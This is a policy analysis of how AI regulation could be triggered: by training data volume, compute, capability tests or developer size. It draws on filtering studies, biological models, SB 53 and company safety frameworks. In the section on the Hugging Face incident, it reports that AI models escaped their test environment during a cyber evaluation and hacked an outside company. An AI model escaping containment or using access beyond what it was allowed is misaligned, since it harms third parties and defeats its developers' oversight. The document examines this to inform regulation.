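A filtered model can still use hazardous information that someone gives it later. When O'Brien and colleagues asked their filtered models questions and included a passage containing the answer, the models did well. Filtering leaves general ability intact, which is enough to understand a document. Adding another safeguard after pretraining helped, but no combination they tried withstood every attack.

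Further training can also teach a model what a filter kept out of its original data. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* resisted additional training on up to about 300 million tokens of related text, more than ten times as much as earlier safeguards could withstand. But 300 million tokens is less than 0.06 percent of the 550 billion used in the original training. Collecting suitable text takes expertise, so it may be a bigger obstacle than paying for the computation.

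Glarou and Jaggi found much less resistance. Their largest filtered model needed about 100,000 tokens of medical papers to predict them as well as an unfiltered model did. Its original training had taken about 20 billion tokens, 200,000 times as many. Part of the disagreement probably comes from the studies' different measures, since a model may relearn the typical wording of medical papers before it learns to answer questions about their content. The studies also differed in model size and subject.

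Glarou and Jaggi then tried a stronger method than filtering, in which every 50 ordinary training steps were followed by one that adjusted the model's parameters to make its predictions on medical documents worse. Undoing this took about 2.1 million tokens, 20 times as many as undoing the filtering, and the model's general performance hardly changed. The suppressed model had processed more medical text than the filtered one but was worse at medicine. Even a count restricted to hazardous tokens could therefore rank two models in the wrong order.

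Filtering also seems to work better for knowledge than for behavior. Other researchers have removed toxic text from training data and found that the models were sometimes easier to manipulate into giving harmful answers. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that a model needs precise facts from a few documents to explain a scientific method, but can be abusive without any special knowledge. Filtering by subject may also miss some text that gives models dangerous abilities. In Anthropic's work on distillation, student models gained such abilities from exchanges that contained little about biology or cybersecurity.

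### Biological models as the best case

Some AI models learn from biological sequences instead of text. A protein language model, for example, learns to fill in hidden amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, and scientists use it to predict the effects of mutations. A data-based rule suits these models better than it suits chatbots, partly because many of them treat each amino acid or DNA letter as one token, which avoids most of the trouble with tokenizers. Data also seems to limit their progress more than compute does, according to Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models*, a 2026 survey of 1,196 models.

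That limit concerns the quality and availability of data as well as the amount. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (October 2026), Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues separated content from quantity. They trained models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters on about 315 billion tokens each, using a full protein database for some and versions without certain viral proteins for others.

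The researchers tested how well each model ranked mutations by their laboratory-measured effects. The table shows how much the rank correlation improved from the smallest model to the largest.

| Training data | Gain on viral proteins | Gain on other proteins |
|---|---|---|
| Full database | 0.196 | 0.232 |
| No viral proteins | 0.071 | 0.231 |

All four gains come from models trained on the same number of tokens. Excluding viral proteins from the training data did not change how much larger models improved on other proteins, but it cut their improvement on viral proteins by about two-thirds.

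The choice of proteins also mattered more than the number removed. In models with 650 million parameters, deleting the proteins of human-infecting viruses, which made up 0.11 percent of the database, raised the loss on viral proteins by 0.102. That was nearly two thirds of the 0.161 increase from deleting all viral proteins and their close relatives, which made up 4.8 percent of the database.

These results are limited because they come from only one model for each combination of size and data, and a single family of viruses accounted for most of the effect in the largest model. The tests measure predictions about proteins, and nobody has worked out how such scores translate into a risk of harm. Excluding proteins from the training data was also a weak safeguard, since further training on them restored nearly all the lost performance with less than half a percent of the pretraining compute.

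### The biological line in Executive Order 14110

The now-revoked Executive Order 14110 is the clearest example of a government basing a regulatory threshold partly on the type of training data. The threshold for reporting was 10^26 operations for most models but 10^23 for those trained "using primarily biological sequence data" (Federal Register, 2023). Companies whose models exceeded it had to report safety test results and the measures protecting the model's parameters from theft.

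The lower threshold made sense because biological models are small. Epoch AI finds that their largest training runs are still about a hundred times smaller than those of frontier models, so a single threshold for all models would have missed every biological model.

The order did not set a data threshold, and its compute threshold of 10^23 FLOP does not correspond to a fixed amount of data. By the formula C ≈ 6ND, a model with 3 billion parameters would reach it after about 5.6 trillion tokens, and a model with 40 billion parameters after about 0.4 trillion. The largest models in the experiment by Maiwald and colleagues used about 5.7 × 10^21 FLOP, well below the threshold, whether or not their training data included viral proteins.

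The word "primarily" created another gap. A general model trained on 10 trillion tokens of ordinary text and 1 trillion tokens of biological sequences would have processed three times as much biological data as those protein models. But only the general threshold of 10^26 operations would apply to it, because biological sequences made up 9 percent of its training data.

Other parts of the order dealt with data more directly. They commissioned a study of the security risks of government-held pathogen data that developers might use to train AI, and required agencies to review their data for information that could help someone develop weapons.

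### Sorting biological data by hazard

Some developers already leave hazardous sequences out of their training data. The Arc Institute excluded the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes (animals, plants, fungi and related organisms) when training Evo 2, a DNA model with 40 billion parameters. The developers of ESM3, a protein model, removed many viral proteins from the data for its open version. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke et al., 2026) reports that both models did poorly on tests involving viruses. But Evo 2 has no unfiltered version for comparison, so it is unclear how much of its weakness came from the exclusion.

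Such exclusions are voluntary and uncommon. Epoch AI found safeguards of any kind in only 3.2 percent of the biological models it surveyed, and more than half of the models with safeguards were large general-purpose language models.

In 2025, more than 100 researchers endorsed controls on biological data at a conference marking 50 years since the Asilomar meeting on genetic engineering. Bloomfield and colleagues followed with a proposal for five Biosecurity Data Levels:

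| Level | Data covered, in general terms |
|---|---|
| 0 | Nearly all biological data, with no restrictions |
| 1 | General patterns in viruses that infect eukaryotes |
| 2 | Traits of viruses that could cause pandemics in animals |
| 3 | Traits of viruses likely to infect humans |
| 4 | Variants of potential pandemic viruses with more dangerous traits |

The restrictions would become stricter at each level and apply mainly to newly created data. The level depends on what a model could learn from the data, and no level has a minimum number of tokens. *BioTIER* (2026) similarly sorts biological content into three risk tiers. Developers could use the tiers to decide which questions a model should refuse or which documents to leave out of training. According to *BioTIER*, only a tiny fraction of biological content relates to methods that could cause a catastrophe.

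Both schemes assume that a model needs hazardous data to learn hazardous skills. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that their levels would need revision if models could acquire those skills from large volumes of more ordinary data. In that case, volume would matter more than it appears to now. Some models already predict traits of viruses from sequences alone.

So far, the evidence mostly supports the assumption. When Maiwald and colleagues removed some virus families from the training data, performance fell mainly on those families and stayed about the same on the rest. NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (2026) reports that large biological models still perform poorly on cases unlike their training data, including mutations in viruses. But Maiwald and colleagues tested models with at most 3 billion parameters, and larger ones might generalize better.

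### Cyber capability

Skill at cyberattacks depends less on rare documents. Information about software flaws is widely available, and the code that helps a model learn to attack programs also helps it learn to write and repair them. A developer could hardly filter out this material without damaging the model's ordinary programming ability.

An attack on a company's network also requires persistence. The attacker has to explore an unfamiliar system, test ideas, interpret error messages and change plans when something fails. Developers can train models for this kind of work through reinforcement learning, by giving them tools and tasks with checkable results. This training may add little to a token count.

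Because errors compound over long tasks, modest gains in reliability can greatly increase the chance of success. An attack of 50 steps that fails if any step fails would succeed about 8 percent of the time at 95 percent reliability per step, and about 78 percent of the time at 99.5 percent. Real models can often recover from a mistake, but compounding helps explain why a capability can seem to appear suddenly.

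Results from the UK AI Security Institute show how fast this capability has grown. The institute builds simulated company networks, called cyber ranges, and measures how far a model can break into them without human help. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to take over a small, weakly defended network. On December 1, the institute reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* that both OpenAI models had compromised its hardest range in every completed run. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had never succeeded. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168.

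Some conditions favored the models. The institute had switched off their safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. But the network was hardened and had no planted weakness, so both models had to do original security research. The institute says the results support OpenAI's decision to rate both models "Critical" for cyber risk.

Nobody outside OpenAI can say whether the successful models were trained on more data than the one that failed. A direct test of the correlation would need exact token counts and range results for the same group of models. The public bands are too coarse for this, since GPT-6 Astra is in the top band with many other leading models. The EU's AI Office can request more precise counts, so it could make the comparison in private.

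Executive Order 14110 also treated cyber risk differently from biological risk. One section covered foreign customers who rent American computers to train models that could help with cyberattacks. Its provisional test was whether training took more than 10^26 operations and used a sufficiently powerful computing cluster. The test had no criterion for the type or amount of data.

### Risks from small models

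If the right data can make up for a model's small size, small models might be dangerous too. *Data-Centric AI Governance* (Gupta, Walker and colleagues, 2024) therefore argues that governance should consider both the size and the content of data sets. In one of its examples, models had to outline the object in an image that matched a description. A specialized model with 170 million parameters scored 81.7 out of 100, compared with 73.4 for a general model with 3 billion. This type of skill is useful for assessing damaged buildings and for selecting military targets.

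Puri (2026), in *Small models, big threats*, examined the risks from models with fewer than 30 billion parameters, mainly fraud, deepfakes, voice cloning and disinformation. Using results for more than 5,000 open models, Puri found that the model size needed for a given benchmark score had fallen about tenfold in a year. Puri also estimated that ten older data-center chips, available second-hand for a few thousand dollars in total, would be enough to repeat each of the well-known past campaigns in the study with small models.

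Lowering a compute threshold would not solve this problem. Puri found that common business and research uses of AI, such as transcribing customer calls or predicting protein structures, take more computation than the harmful campaigns. A threshold low enough to stop the campaigns would also cover those uses.

A token threshold would cover some small models that a compute threshold misses, such as Qwen3-1.7B with its 36 trillion training tokens. But it would cover them because of their long training, which has little to do with fraud. It would probably miss many models that clone voices or alter images, since these can be very small and may not learn from text at all. Puri also concedes that nobody has fully shown that models of this size could carry out the campaigns successfully.

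The main reply is that laws on frontier AI aim to prevent catastrophes, and the most dangerous capabilities have appeared first in the largest developers' models. In 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 and ChatGPT Agent because of concerns about biological and chemical weapons. In 2026, the same two companies' models were the first to beat the UK institute's cyber ranges. On this view, police and consumer protection agencies can deal with voice-cloning fraud, while frontier laws focus on a few companies.

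The reply is convincing for cyberattacks, where the institute has tested successive models and found that the weaker ones fail. It is less convincing for biology, because testers have mostly evaluated large models. Epoch AI found that only 2.3 percent of biological models came with any evaluation of dangerous abilities, and large language models accounted for about two thirds of those evaluations. It is therefore unclear whether specialized models are safe or just untested.

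Regulators also have only limited time after the first model gains a dangerous skill. O'Brien and colleagues cite estimates that open models lag six to twelve months behind closed ones, and users can remove an open model's safeguards. If a dangerous skill followed the trend Puri found for benchmarks, one that first appeared in a model with 400 billion parameters could appear in a model with 4 billion about two years later. The smaller model might well have been trained on more tokens.

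## Is training compute a better trigger?

Training compute is a better trigger than data volume, mainly because it reflects model size and because someone other than the developer can often check it. It is still a poor measure of risk. In December 2026, Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it had released that year fell below the 10^26 threshold in California's law. But most objections to a compute threshold apply at least as strongly to a data threshold.

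### Compute and data volume on the six tests

Heim and Koessler conclude that compute is much more suitable as an initial filter than the other quantities they consider. The table compares compute and data volume on the six tests from their list.

| Test | Training compute | Data volume |
|---|---|---|
| Tracks risk | Weakly | More weakly |
| Can be measured | Yes, to within about 30 percent | Only once the law defines what to count |
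| Known before training | Yes | Yes |
| Can be checked from outside | Often | Rarely |
| Hard to game | Mostly | No |
| Spares small developers | Mostly | No |

Training compute tracks risk better than data volume does because it also reflects the size of the model. This advantage is clear only among models of about the same age. In the earlier comparison of 12 models, compute did much better than tokens only when the three oldest models were excluded.

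Neither training compute nor data volume has a standard definition. A law based on operation counts has to specify which training stages to include and how to treat number formats, since newer chips carry out many more operations per second on 8-bit numbers than on 16-bit ones. Such choices matter less for compute than for data because compute varies so widely. Heim and Koessler report that training compute has grown about fourfold a year, so an error of 30 percent, the margin the EU allows, equals about two months of growth. The choice of tokenizer alone can change a token count by nearly 60 percent, while the published counts for the 12 models differed by less than a factor of three.

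Developers plan both compute and data volume before training begins, so neither does better on the third test. Reinforcement learning makes both harder to forecast, because a developer may continue it for as long as the model keeps improving.

A developer can stay under a token threshold by training a larger model on less text. This does not work with a compute threshold, because a model trained with fewer operations is generally weaker if the training methods stay the same. Heim and Koessler do not regard better algorithms as a way of gaming the threshold, because algorithmic progress improves the whole field gradually. Distillation is a more serious loophole.

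Compute also tracks what a developer can afford. At Heim and Koessler's rate of about $7 million for 10^25 operations, a run that crosses California's threshold costs about $70 million. Hugging Face's 3-billion-parameter SmolLM3 would cross a 10-trillion-token threshold after about 2 × 10^23 operations, which would cost about $140,000 at the same rate.

### Why chips are easier to govern than text

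Girish Sastry, Lennart Heim and colleagues explain in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) why outsiders can verify training compute. A large training run needs thousands of specialized chips, usually in one place, and they use so much electricity that the site is hard to hide. Only one company can use a chip at a time, so governments and suppliers can deny access to it. The supply chain is also concentrated. Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures nearly all the advanced ones, and the Dutch company ASML alone makes the lithography machines needed to produce them.

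Text has none of these properties. At about 4.2 bytes per token, 15 trillion tokens take up 63 terabytes, which fits on three large hard drives. Copying the text costs almost nothing and leaves the owner's copy intact. Anyone can download FineWeb's 15 trillion tokens for free. A government could hardly stop a developer from obtaining that much text, but export controls can make it difficult to obtain the 16,000 or so chips that Meta used to train its largest Llama 3 model.

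The advantage of governing chips shrinks if dangerous models need less compute. At 40 percent of its top speed, Nvidia's H100 chip performs about 1.4 × 10^18 operations an hour. A training run of 10^26 operations would occupy 100,000 of these chips for about a month. A run of 10^24 would need only 1,000 chips for the same time, and a site that small is much easier to overlook.

### What a cloud provider can confirm

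A company that rents out chips can estimate a customer's training compute without seeing the model or the data:

1. It checks how many chips the customer used and for how long, which it already records for billing.
2. It multiplies the total chip time by the chip's top speed. The result is the most computation the customer could have carried out.
3. It lowers this figure to allow for time the chips spent waiting for data or for one another. Power use and the chips' activity counters indicate how hard they were working.
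4. It checks whether the activity looks like training. In a large training run, thousands of chips exchange data constantly for weeks, while much smaller groups of chips can answer users' requests.

Llama 3 405B can serve as an example, although Meta trained it in its own data centers. According to Meta, training took 30.84 million hours of H100 time, and the chip's top speed is 989 trillion operations per second. The upper limit is therefore:

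(30.84 × 10^6) × 3,600 × (989 × 10^12) ≈ 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP

Meta's chips ran at about 40 percent of their top speed. Accounting for this lowers the estimate to 4.4 × 10^25 FLOP, about 16 percent above the figure Meta reported. Without this adjustment, the model would appear to exceed California's threshold.

Several of the largest developers, including Google and Meta, own data centers, so no independent provider has a record of what they do there. A regulator would need to rely on chip sales, electricity use or inspections instead. Developers that rent chips could split a training run among several providers. Reinforcement learning also makes training harder to recognize, because much of it consists of generating answers, which models also do in ordinary use.

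A provider cannot confirm a token count from chip time alone, because the count also depends on the model's size.

### The case for and against compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler want compute thresholds to give regulators a view of potentially risky models and to make companies invest in understanding the risks. A developer whose model exceeded the threshold would have to notify the regulator and evaluate the model. Heim and Koessler would also allow precautionary safeguards based on compute, provided regulators could remove them if they proved unnecessary.

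They acknowledge that some alternatives track risk better, including direct risk estimates, capability tests and "effective compute", which adjusts the number of operations for algorithmic improvements. But all three are much harder to measure, and risk estimates and capability tests come too late to serve as a first filter. Regulators could use them later, or combine compute with the number of users to identify the most widely used models.

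One part of their argument is out of date. They recommended counting only pretraining compute, partly because fine-tuning usually added only about 1 percent to it. Apart from one small robotics model, the most it added in the cases they knew of was about 14 percent. A year later, xAI reported spending roughly as much compute on reinforcement learning for Grok 4 as on pretraining.

Sara Hooker, who led the AI company Cohere's research lab, argues in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes too quickly for a fixed threshold. Smaller models often overtake larger ones within a year or so, and developers can improve a finished model by adding tools or step-by-step reasoning, which takes little or no extra training compute. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* describes compute as the most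 attractive of the thresholds based on development costs, but recommends combining it with other measures for most purposes.

Heim and Koessler reply that Hooker gives too little attention to what compute thresholds are supposed to do. A first filter only selects models for closer examination, so it doesn't have to rank them correctly.

This is a good answer to the concern that a threshold will cover harmless models. The developer has to notify the regulator and run some tests, and the regulator can then lift any further duties. But it does not address dangerous models that fall below the threshold. The law requires no closer examination of them, and the regulator may not learn of the mistake until one causes harm. A first filter therefore needs a fairly low threshold, which covers more developers.

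### Do the objections apply to data volume too?

One of Hooker's examples favors data volume over compute. Falcon 180B, released in 2023, was trained on 3.5 trillion tokens with about 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP. Llama 3 8B outperformed it the next year with about a fifth of the compute and four times as much data. Of the two measures, only token count ranks the two models in order of performance. But developers had begun to train small models on more data by then, so the higher token count partly reflects a later release date, which a regulator can observe directly.

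Algorithmic progress weakens both thresholds, but it affects tokens more. If the compute needed for a given result falls by a factor of 2.8 each year, a model trained with about 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP can match one trained with 10^26 FLOP a year earlier. If the improvement works like extra data, the number of tokens needed falls by the same factor. The highest published token count among the 12 models is only slightly more than 2.8 times the lowest, so one year of progress could offset almost all of the difference. Offsetting the difference in compute would take nearly four years.

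Some improvements also help mainly in large training runs. Davidson gives an invented example in which a change in model design improves efficiency by a factor of 1.1 at 10^20 FLOP and 4 at 10^25 FLOP. Developers far below a compute threshold would gain less from such a change, so they would take longer to match the models above it. A token threshold lacks this protection, because a developer can use an enormous amount of compute on a moderate number of tokens.

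**Inference-time compute**, the computation a model uses while answering, can raise capability after training has ended. Suppose a model solves a difficult task in 10 percent of its attempts and a program can recognize a correct solution. If the attempts are independent, 20 of them give an 88 percent chance of at least one success (1 − 0.9^20). Training compute and data volume stay the same, so neither threshold captures the improvement. But regulators who already measure training compute could use similar methods to measure the computation spent running a model, which they could not do by extending a count of training data.

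Reinforcement learning is a larger problem for token counts. According to Lorica, Anthropic warned that a limit on pretraining would encourage developers to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems. A threshold based on pretraining tokens would create a similar incentive. California's compute total includes reinforcement learning, so moving compute there from pretraining doesn't lower the total. Including reinforcement learning in a token count would have little effect unless the law also counted the tokens in the model's own attempts.

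**Distillation** gets around both thresholds, but compute is somewhat easier to correct, because a regulator can add the operations that generated the teacher's answers.

### The Hugging Face incident

The first major test of California's law came in late July 2026, when two models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their test environment, reached the internet and hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data sets. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes days later. OpenAI disclosed its incident even though California's law did not require it to. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that state officials said the incident did not meet the law's reporting threshold.

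Explanations for this differ. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, blames reliance on the compute threshold, according to a Chinese technology news report, IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). SB 53 only encourages developers to report incidents involving models below the threshold, according to the text on the legal site Counsel Stack. Legislators had narrowed the bill to exclude these models in response to opponents' concerns, according to a California Assembly analysis.

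In August, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to frontier models still in training or evaluation, and to require developers to monitor those models for serious incidents. OpenAI had opposed the law before it passed.

SB 53's definition of a reportable incident was probably an obstacle too. It counts a developer's loss of control over a frontier model only if that loss causes death or bodily injury. It also covers catastrophic harm and some cases in which a model deceives its developer, but a hack that injures nobody would often fall outside the definition.

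The incident is therefore weak evidence against the 10^26 figure itself. A lower threshold would have made a difference only if the two models were below the current one, which is hard to know because AI companies usually keep their training compute secret. Even if a lower compute threshold or a token threshold had covered the models, the definition of an incident might have excluded the hack.

### California's November report

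In September, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered a review of California's AI safety laws. The state's Government Operations Agency wrote the resulting report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, after consulting four outside experts and the Office of Emergency Services. The announcement of November 18, the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), lists the main recommendations:

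- The state should set baseline standards for all AI companies, instead of letting companies write their own.
- Companies should undergo independent testing during training, development and deployment.
- Companies should report more types of incidents and have verified plans for containing their models.
- The state should be able to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency.
- The state should have the power to limit recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input.

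Testing during development and wider incident reporting would address the July escapes more directly than a new compute threshold would. Standards for all companies would make the threshold less important, since a developer below it would still have some safety duties. But the announcement also calls for independent oversight of "powerful AI models", and the legislature would need a way to decide which models count as powerful.

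Changing California's existing definition of a "large developer" requires new legislation. An earlier version of SB 53 would have let the Attorney General update the definition to keep up with technology, according to another California Assembly analysis. Legislators removed that power. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on the recommendations after taking office in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

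*Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment think tank, describes SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for later policy. It says that early decisions, including which companies to cover, will shape California's approach for years. The compute threshold affects this evidence because the state will learn less about models below it.

### The dispute over 10^25

On December 4, McCandlish said that most of the Claude models Anthropic had released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, some considerably less. They included models that had advanced the frontier of AI capability. *backslashN's Shortform*, a LessWrong discussion (backslashN, 2026), relays a clarification that the totals cover post-training as well as pretraining.

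Vladimir Nesov notes in the same discussion that Anthropic's strongest models, Claude Mythos and Claude Fable, may be exceptions, trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. If either was, Anthropic is still a frontier developer under SB 53, but it does not have to publish the reports that the law requires at release for its models below the threshold.

McCandlish attributes much of the recent progress to better algorithms and expects AI to speed up research on them. A METR employee quoted by Don't Worry About the Vase thinks gains in compute efficiency are a very large part of the acceleration in AI research. If they are right, models trained with less than 10^26 FLOP will keep getting more capable even if training runs stay the same size.

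Participants in the forum discussion also consider how the disclosure affects international agreements that would rely on monitoring large groups of chips. If frontier models need less compute than outsiders assumed, a country could secretly train one with fewer chips. Nesov replies that this depends on how much compute the more dangerous capabilities require, which may still be 10^26 FLOP or more.

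Anthropic described the 10^26 threshold as a starting point when it supported SB 53. Since June 2026 it has recommended a threshold of 10^25 for models from large developers, the same figure the EU uses. IT之家 reports that McCandlish expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most other developers. Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors, so more of its capable models would fall between the two thresholds.

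David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected to the proposed threshold of 10^25 FLOP on November 30. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports his argument that the threshold would cover developers of much less capable systems, because it is about a hundred times below the roughly 10^27 FLOP he associates with leading models. He also argued that compliance would cost small companies relatively more, which could give large ones such as Anthropic an advantage.

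McCandlish's figures weaken the first argument. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models used less than ten times the proposed threshold, and a rule set close to 10^27 FLOP would miss them all. The second argument depends on whether the law also considers company size. A final training run of 10^25 FLOP costs about $7 million, which a well-funded startup could afford. SB 53 reserves its strictest duties for companies with more than $500 million in revenue, and Anthropic's proposal applies to large developers. If that size condition stays in place, most small companies would avoid the heaviest costs, but Sacks's concern would be much stronger without it.

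### Fixed and relative thresholds

More models cross a fixed threshold each year as chips improve and companies spend more on them. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025), Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning projected how many would do so by the end of 2028:

| Threshold | Models above it, 90 percent interval |
|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | 103 to 306 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 45 to 148 |

They also expected the number of new models above each threshold to rise every year. In 2025, Epoch AI similarly projected about 10 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by 2026 and more than 200 by 2030.

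These projections estimate regulators' workload, not the number of dangerous models. Heim and Koessler note that a threshold might need to move in either direction. Better algorithms are a reason to lower it, because they let developers train a more capable model with the same amount of compute. Reasons for raising it would be evidence that models just above the threshold pose little risk, or better defenses in society.

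A relative threshold moves with the largest training run so far. For example, it might cover every model trained with at least a tenth as much compute as the largest one. If the largest run used 10^26 FLOP, the threshold would be 10^25, and after a run of 10^27, it would rise to 10^26. Kumar and Manning projected that a rule like this would cover about 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028, so the regulator's workload would stay fairly stable.

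But a relative threshold works badly when some developers are much more efficient than others. If the largest run used 10^27 FLOP, the figure Sacks gives for leading models, the threshold would be 10^26 and most of Anthropic's 2026 models would fall below it. One company could also raise the threshold for everyone by training a very large but mediocre model, and the law could then stop covering models that were still dangerous. Developers would also need to know the size of the largest run, which companies usually keep secret.

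A relative threshold on data volume would separate models even less. The largest training set among the 12 models contained 40 trillion tokens, so a threshold at one-tenth of the largest would be 4 trillion tokens, which would cover all 12 models and Qwen3-1.7B. The same rule for compute would set the threshold at 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP and cover six of the 12.

### Would a separate data threshold add anything?

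Training compute already includes the number of tokens, since C ≈ 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens. A separate data threshold therefore adds information only if the token count helps assess the risks of a model whose compute is already known. With compute fixed, a higher token count means fewer parameters.

The Chinchilla scaling law can be used to estimate how much this matters. The table applies it, with the corrected constants from Besiroglu and colleagues, to five hypothetical models, each trained with 10^25 FLOP.

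| Tokens | Parameters | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 trillion | 667 billion | 1.915 |
| 5 trillion | 333 billion | 1.912 |
| 10 trillion | 167 billion | 1.914 |
| 20 trillion | 83 billion | 1.922 |
| 40 trillion | 42 billion | 1.937 |

With compute held fixed, the predicted loss varies by only about 0.01 between 2.5 trillion and 20 trillion tokens. A tenfold increase in compute, with a good balance between model size and data, would lower it by about 0.03. Above roughly 5 trillion tokens, adding data without adding compute raises the predicted loss, because the model has to be smaller. A threshold of 20 trillion tokens would therefore pick out models predicted to be slightly weaker than others trained with the same compute. As before, these numbers come from applying the formula well beyond the range of the experiments behind it.

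The token count does indicate how much compute a model needs to run. With the same compute, the model with 83 billion parameters can generate four times as many tokens as the one with 333 billion. It could use them to reason for longer or make more attempts, which might more than offset its slightly higher loss. It also needs fewer chips, so more people could run a leaked copy. But a regulator could get the same information from the number of parameters, which doesn't depend on a tokenizer or a definition of duplicates.

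Token counts can also help a regulator interpret a compute total. Suppose a developer reports 6 × 10^25 FLOP for a model with 400 billion parameters pretrained on 15 trillion tokens. Pretraining accounts for about 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, so the remaining 40 percent must have gone to reinforcement learning, synthetic data or something else. The regulator needs the token count for this calculation, but a threshold would not provide it.

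A law that used both a compute threshold and a data threshold would have to specify whether a model must exceed both or only one. If it required both, developers could escape coverage by training larger models on fewer tokens. Covering models that exceed either threshold would avoid this problem and catch some models that a compute threshold alone would miss.

In the 12-model comparison, adding a threshold of 20 trillion tokens to the 10^25 FLOP threshold would cover three more of the five most capable models: Qwen3-235B-A22B, GLM-5 and Kimi K2.5. It would also cover Llama 4 Scout and Llama 4 Maverick, which score below the capability cutoff. Lowering the compute threshold to 4.5 × 10^24 FLOP would cover the same three capable models and only one additional weaker model, Llama 3.1 70B. Unlike the token threshold, it would not cover Qwen3-1.7B.

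## Could tests of capability or the developer's size replace both?

Capability tests are a better guide than data volume or compute to which safeguards a model needs, because they measure the abilities that worry regulators. They work less well for deciding whom a law covers, since the results come late and someone must first have a duty to test. The developer's size can be used to decide this earlier, but it misses small companies with risky models. A law can use an easily obtained measure to decide who must test, and the test results to decide which duties follow, though data volume would be a poor choice for the first measure.

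### How a capability trigger works

Leading AI companies already use capability triggers in their voluntary safety frameworks. The method has four steps:

1. Name a severe harm, such as a cyberattack on critical infrastructure.
2. Work out which abilities a model would need to contribute to that harm.
3. Test the model for those abilities.
4. Attach duties to the result.

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), for example, identifies the main ways a model could lead to severe harm and defines a "critical capability level" as the minimum set of abilities the model would need to do so. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) take a similar approach. The table gives one trigger from each company.

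| Company | Ability that counts | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Significantly helping people with basic technical training to make biological or chemical weapons | Filters that block dangerous exchanges, access controls, and protection of the model's parameters against theft |
| Google | Helping with high-impact cyberattacks enough to add severe expected harm | Stronger security for the parameters, and a written case that the model is safe before its release outside the company |
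| OpenAI | Finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help | Safeguards during development as well as before release |

### One threshold from test to consequence

OpenAI's framework has two levels of capability, "High" for the ability to amplify existing routes to severe harm and "Critical" for the ability to open unprecedented new ones. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it meets the condition in the table, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal.

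GPT-6 Astra was the first model to reach that level. The events all took place in 2026:

| Date | What OpenAI found or did |
|---|---|
| August 7 | Announced that it could not rule out the Critical level, tightened security and paused work on Astra that did not meet the new rules |
| August 18 | Reported that its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold |
| August 28 | Restarted a large run that it had paused |
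| September 1 | Announced that Astra met the Critical level |
| September 3 | Released Astra, with its most advanced cyber abilities open only to selected users |

The first announcement, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), relied on a few days of internal tests and expert assessments. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the later evidence. Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. In expert-led tests, it also found previously unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and combined them into working attacks.

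The duties required a lot of computation. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that monitoring takes about 20 percent as much computation as the activity it monitors. But it is hard to say how much of this resulted from the threshold, because OpenAI had already paused some training for two weeks in response to the Hugging Face hack in July, which did not involve Astra.

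OpenAI also used its own judgment to choose the tests, interpret the results and decide that its safeguards were good enough for release. The threshold refers to "many" well-protected systems, and the expert tests OpenAI described covered one browser and one operating system. According to *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, the company had not yet specified how it would respond to a Critical model.

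### What tests capture that training inputs miss

A capability test gives the same result regardless of how a model acquired an ability. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) gives the example of o1-mini, a small reasoning model from OpenAI that almost certainly took less than 10^26 operations to train but outperformed many frontier models at coding and mathematics. A test would also detect the gains from distillation, which can double a model's score on a reasoning test while adding less than 0.1 percent to its token count.

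Tests can also keep regulation from covering harmless models. A test of hazardous knowledge would distinguish the filtered models in the biology experiments from the unfiltered ones, whereas a token threshold would treat them alike because they processed the same number of tokens.

To avoid a capability trigger, a developer would have to make the model weaker at the tested skill or conceal what the model can do. Training a larger model on less text would not avoid the trigger.

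### Results come late

Nobody can test a model before it exists, so duties that begin only when a model passes a test come too late to protect it from theft during training or to keep it away from the internet. Testing can also cause harm. In the Hugging Face incident, the models broke into another company's systems during a cyber evaluation called ExploitGym. At the time, OpenAI had not yet rated any model Critical.

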